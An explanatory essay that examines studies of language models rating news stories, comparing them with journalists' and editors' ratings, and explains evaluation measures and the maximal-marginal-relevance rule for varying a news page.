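Swedish Radio's editors still judged every story themselves. *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams* tested whether a language model could judge stories from written instructions. Nick Hagar and three colleagues at Northwestern University chose a subject they knew well, generative AI in newsrooms. They wanted the model to find "use cases", examples of newsrooms using such tools that a reporter might follow up.

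The researchers collected 63 articles describing 144 use cases and revised their prompt after studying the model's errors. The final prompt defined a use case as newsworthy if it bears on current issues, could affect many people, could cause controversy and makes sense to a general audience. The last criterion counted double. The prompt then listed four questions: "Is it true? Is it new? Is it interesting? Is it important?" The model had only the article, so it could do little to answer the first question.

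Three of the researchers marked 75 use cases in a sample of 20 articles, and five OpenAI models then looked for them. The best, called o3, found 72 of the 75 and flagged 7 other items that the researchers had not marked. Precision is the share of flagged items that were correct, and recall is the share of correct items that the model found. F1 combines them:

precision = 72 / (72 + 7) = 0.91

recall = 72 / 75 = 0.96

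F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.94

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A model that flagged one correct use case and missed the other 74 would have perfect precision but an F1 of 0.03. GPT-5, a newer model than o3, scored only 0.755, mainly because it flagged 24 items that the researchers had not marked. OpenAI has since replaced all five models. The test mostly measured careful reading, since the prompt was to find every major use case that an article mentioned, whether or not it was news.

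The harder test was to rate how newsworthy each use case was, from 1 to 5. Hagar and colleagues compared the models' ratings with the average of the three researchers' ratings. The model o4-mini came within one point in 92 per cent of cases and matched exactly in 46 per cent. On a five-point scale, one point is a generous margin. The study also reports a measure that allows for this:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (variance of the human ratings)

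A program that gave every use case the researchers' average rating would score 0. All five models scored below 0, and the best, o4-mini, scored −0.81. Its mean squared error was about 0.82, which implies that the human ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.67. If those ratings followed a bell curve, a program that gave the average rating every time would have come within one point in roughly 86 per cent of cases. Part of the models' error came from rating almost everything too high, which is easy to correct. They ranked the use cases somewhat as the researchers did, with correlations of up to 0.52.

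The researchers barely agreed with one another either. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29 for pairs of researchers, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed this much even though they shared a subject, a project and presumably much of their idea of news, so a model could hardly have matched them all.

The team then ran the system for a week on articles from Google Alerts. Each day's run took about 12 minutes and cost about 15 cents, and the week produced 274 use cases from 89 articles. A reporter on the team who covered the subject rated a random sample of 20. The reporter's average rating was close to the model's (3.47 against 3.27), but the two ratings were within one point of each other on only 47 per cent of the items. The reporter agreed with the model on about half of the use cases it rated 4 or 5. Three of those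 were new to the reporter.

The model overrated vague descriptions such as "AI-driven investigative tools", for which the reporter wanted concrete details. It gave too much weight to technical novelty and too little to practical effects, although the prompt had told it to consider how many people a development might affect. The system listed four duplicates in the sample because the model read articles one at a time and never compared them.

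### Twenty-seven editors and eight models

The European Broadcasting Union tried something similar with the values of public broadcasting. In its project A European Perspective, public broadcasters share about 2,000 new stories a day. Mel and Noir (2025), in *Public Service Algorithm*, report that a committee of mostly senior editors wrote four criteria for choosing among them. Each criterion has a scoring guide with five conditions, worth one point each.

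| Criterion | What the story should do | One of its five conditions | Reliability of the editors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth analysis | Explain an important issue with expert analysis | Names at least two sources | 0.94 |
| Cross-border relevance | Matter to a broad European audience | Includes original reporting | 0.89 |
| Diversity | Add voices from under-reported communities | Includes a personal view or testimony | 0.79 |
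| Forward looking | Show constructive approaches to shared problems | Gives details of at least one such approach | 0.75 |

The definitions for editors were short because the committee trusted experienced journalists to fill in the rest. The definitions for language models were longer and specified, for example, which groups count as linguistic minorities. Of the 30 editors invited, 27 rated at least some of 30 randomly chosen articles. Eight models rated the same articles in English translation.

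The figures in the last column look far better than the Northwestern team's kappas, but they measure something else. They show how stable the average of the whole panel is, and averaging hides a great deal of disagreement. If *r* is the reliability of one editor's ratings and *k* is the number of editors, the reliability of their average is

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If 15 editors had rated every article, a panel reliability of 0.75 would mean a reliability of only about 0.16 for one editor. One editor's diversity ratings averaged 0.18 out of 5, and another's averaged 3.2. A broadcaster would get more consistent choices by copying the panel than by copying whichever editor was on duty.

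Mel and Noir ranked the articles by their average ratings and compared the top five. Qwen, a Chinese model, and Mistral NeMo, a small French one, each chose four of the editors' five. The paper calls this a 75 per cent overlap, but four out of five is 80. Picking five articles at random from 30 would match fewer than one on average. A second measure, NDCG, also considers order:

DCG = Σ (editors' rating of the article in place *i*) / log₂(*i* + 1)

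The article in first place counts in full, and the one in fifth place counts for about 39 per cent. Dividing by the DCG of the editors' own ranking gives NDCG, which is 1 for a perfect list. Qwen scored 0.95, GPT-4o 0.93 and Mistral Large 0.51, so results from the same written values depended heavily on the model. The test used only 30 articles, and most editors gave many of them 0 for diversity, so the order of the models could easily change in a larger test.

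The scoring guides also show how turning a value into points changes it. A thorough report on Sami reindeer herders can earn a point for covering an ethnic minority, another for a personal testimony and a third for explaining their difficulties. To get full marks for diversity, it would also have to focus on age or disability and on a gender or sexual minority. Likewise, an article earns a point for "verifiable facts" if it gives sources for its statements. Tuchman's reporters met that standard when they printed a senator's claim and the secretary of defence's denial without finding out who was right.

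The system is in use. According to a leaflet on Yepnews, the project's website, the software processes every article in the broadcasters' shared news hub to help editors find stories.

### A formula for variety

Mr. Gates turned down good stories when he already had too much on their subject, but ratings like these judge one story at a time. Software can take the rest of the page into account with a standard rule called maximal marginal relevance. It fills the page one place at a time, each time choosing the story with the highest value of

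λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to any story already chosen

Relevance is the story's own score, from 0 to 1. Similarity can be the cosine similarity that pipelines use to find duplicates. λ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much weight relevance gets relative to variety.

In an invented example, a page has four stories to arrange. The last three have a similarity of 0.05 to one another. The verdict goes first because it has the highest relevance and nothing is on the page yet. The system then chooses the second story from the others, with λ at 0.7.

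| Story | Relevance | Similarity to the verdict | Score for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court convicts former minister of fraud | 0.95 | – | already chosen |
| Minister's lawyer promises an appeal | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.63 − 0.255 = 0.375 |
| Hospital to close its maternity ward | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.49 − 0.03 = 0.46 |
| Frost destroys the apple crop | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 − 0.015 = 0.335 |

The hospital takes second place. For third place, the appeal still scores 0.375 and the frost 0.335, so the appeal takes it. With λ at 0.9, the appeal would have come second, ahead of the hospital, and with λ at 0.5 it would have come last, behind the apples. On a page with room for only three stories, the person who sets λ decides whether readers learn about the appeal or the frost.

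The rule handles repetition well, and more consistently than a tired editor might. But it covers only part of proportion, because it orders stories without deciding how long each should be. It also ranks a story lower for resembling one above it. A denial closely resembles the report it denies, so the rule would push it down the page, whereas an editor might print the lawyer's answer directly under the verdict out of fairness to the convicted man.

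### What the rules leave out

The diversity rule compares a story only with others on the same page. If the paper has reported the threat to the maternity ward for five days in a row, an editor knows that a sixth report adds little unless the hospital has decided something. A programmer could make the rule compare each story with last week's pages as well, but it would then penalise the report of the final decision, which readers have been waiting for, because it resembles the previous five. Similarly, the model given the Northwestern prompt had to judge whether a use case was new without a record of what the reporter already knew.

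None of these systems holds a story back. The diversity rule always returns a story, however poor the best remaining one is, and the public broadcasters' criteria award points for what an article contains when the model processes it. A programmer can write a rule to hold any report of a death until a second source confirms it, but he has to know in advance what the story needs. Editors often hold a story because something about it seems wrong and they want to find out what.

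Editors can't easily write down reasons they have never put into words, and Mr. Gates sometimes could not remember his by one in the morning. *The Algorithmic Gut Feeling* (Hartley and Thylstrup, 2024) examines what happens when journalists have to articulate this "doxa", the beliefs a group takes for granted, for work on AI. *Designing What's News*, a study of a personalisation algorithm, found that editors worried about losing control and struggled to build even two ordinary news values, timeliness and localness, into the algorithm. A flood warning goes out of date faster than a film review, and "local" may mean a street or a county.

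Journalists can state some of their unspoken reasons once they see a machine get something wrong. After a week of using the model's suggestions, the Northwestern reporter could list what they lacked: concrete cases, business details, technical specifics, the scale and timing of the project, and named people to call. The next version of the prompt could include all five.

### What people can check

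The best argument for writing values down is that other people can then read and test them. Anyone can see from the public broadcasters' diversity guide that a story about a single minority can earn at most three of the five points, or run last year's pages again with λ at 0.5 and count what would have changed. Nobody could test a wire editor's judgment this way. White needed a week of one editor's notes to learn how he chose, and some of the notes may have hidden the real reason.

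Written values still depend on who wrote them. David Caswell, a consultant who worked at the BBC during Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, told the Reuters Institute that the newsroom missed the public's anger because its journalists all lived inside the M25, the motorway around London. Those journalists would probably have written criteria with the same blind spot. Readership figures can expose such a gap but don't explain it. Martin Schori, who used to run editorial AI at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet*, said its figures showed that women read little of its political coverage. He suspected the cause was the way the paper covered politics, rather than a dislike of politics among women.

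In 2026 researchers began writing standards with larger groups of experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a method that turns discussions with specialists in journalism, law, foreign policy and other fields into written editorial standards, with a bipartisan board of advisers. The method was first used to judge how AI models report the news, not to choose stories. In a related test, Wilde and colleagues had experts apply such standards to the neutrality of AI answers. The experts' agreement on the final set of answers was 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was far above the Northwestern researchers' figure. Agreeing on standards beforehand probably helped, though neutrality may also be easier to judge than newsworthiness.

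An AI judge then applied the experts' standard for political lean and scored a weighted F1 of 0.79, which counts each category in proportion to its size. The score fell to 0.73 when every category counted equally, so the judge was probably worse at the rarer ones. It is accurate enough to screen thousands of answers for political lean, but it makes enough mistakes that someone should read a sample of its verdicts.

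A published prompt does not fully explain a decision, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. Mel and Noir had their models write a reason before each rating so that journalists could examine it, but a plausible reason may not be what produced the score. Publishing a prompt still makes ordinary mistakes easier to find. For example, the Northwestern prompt has the model rate each article's usefulness from 1 to 10, but the paper describes a scale of 1 to 5.
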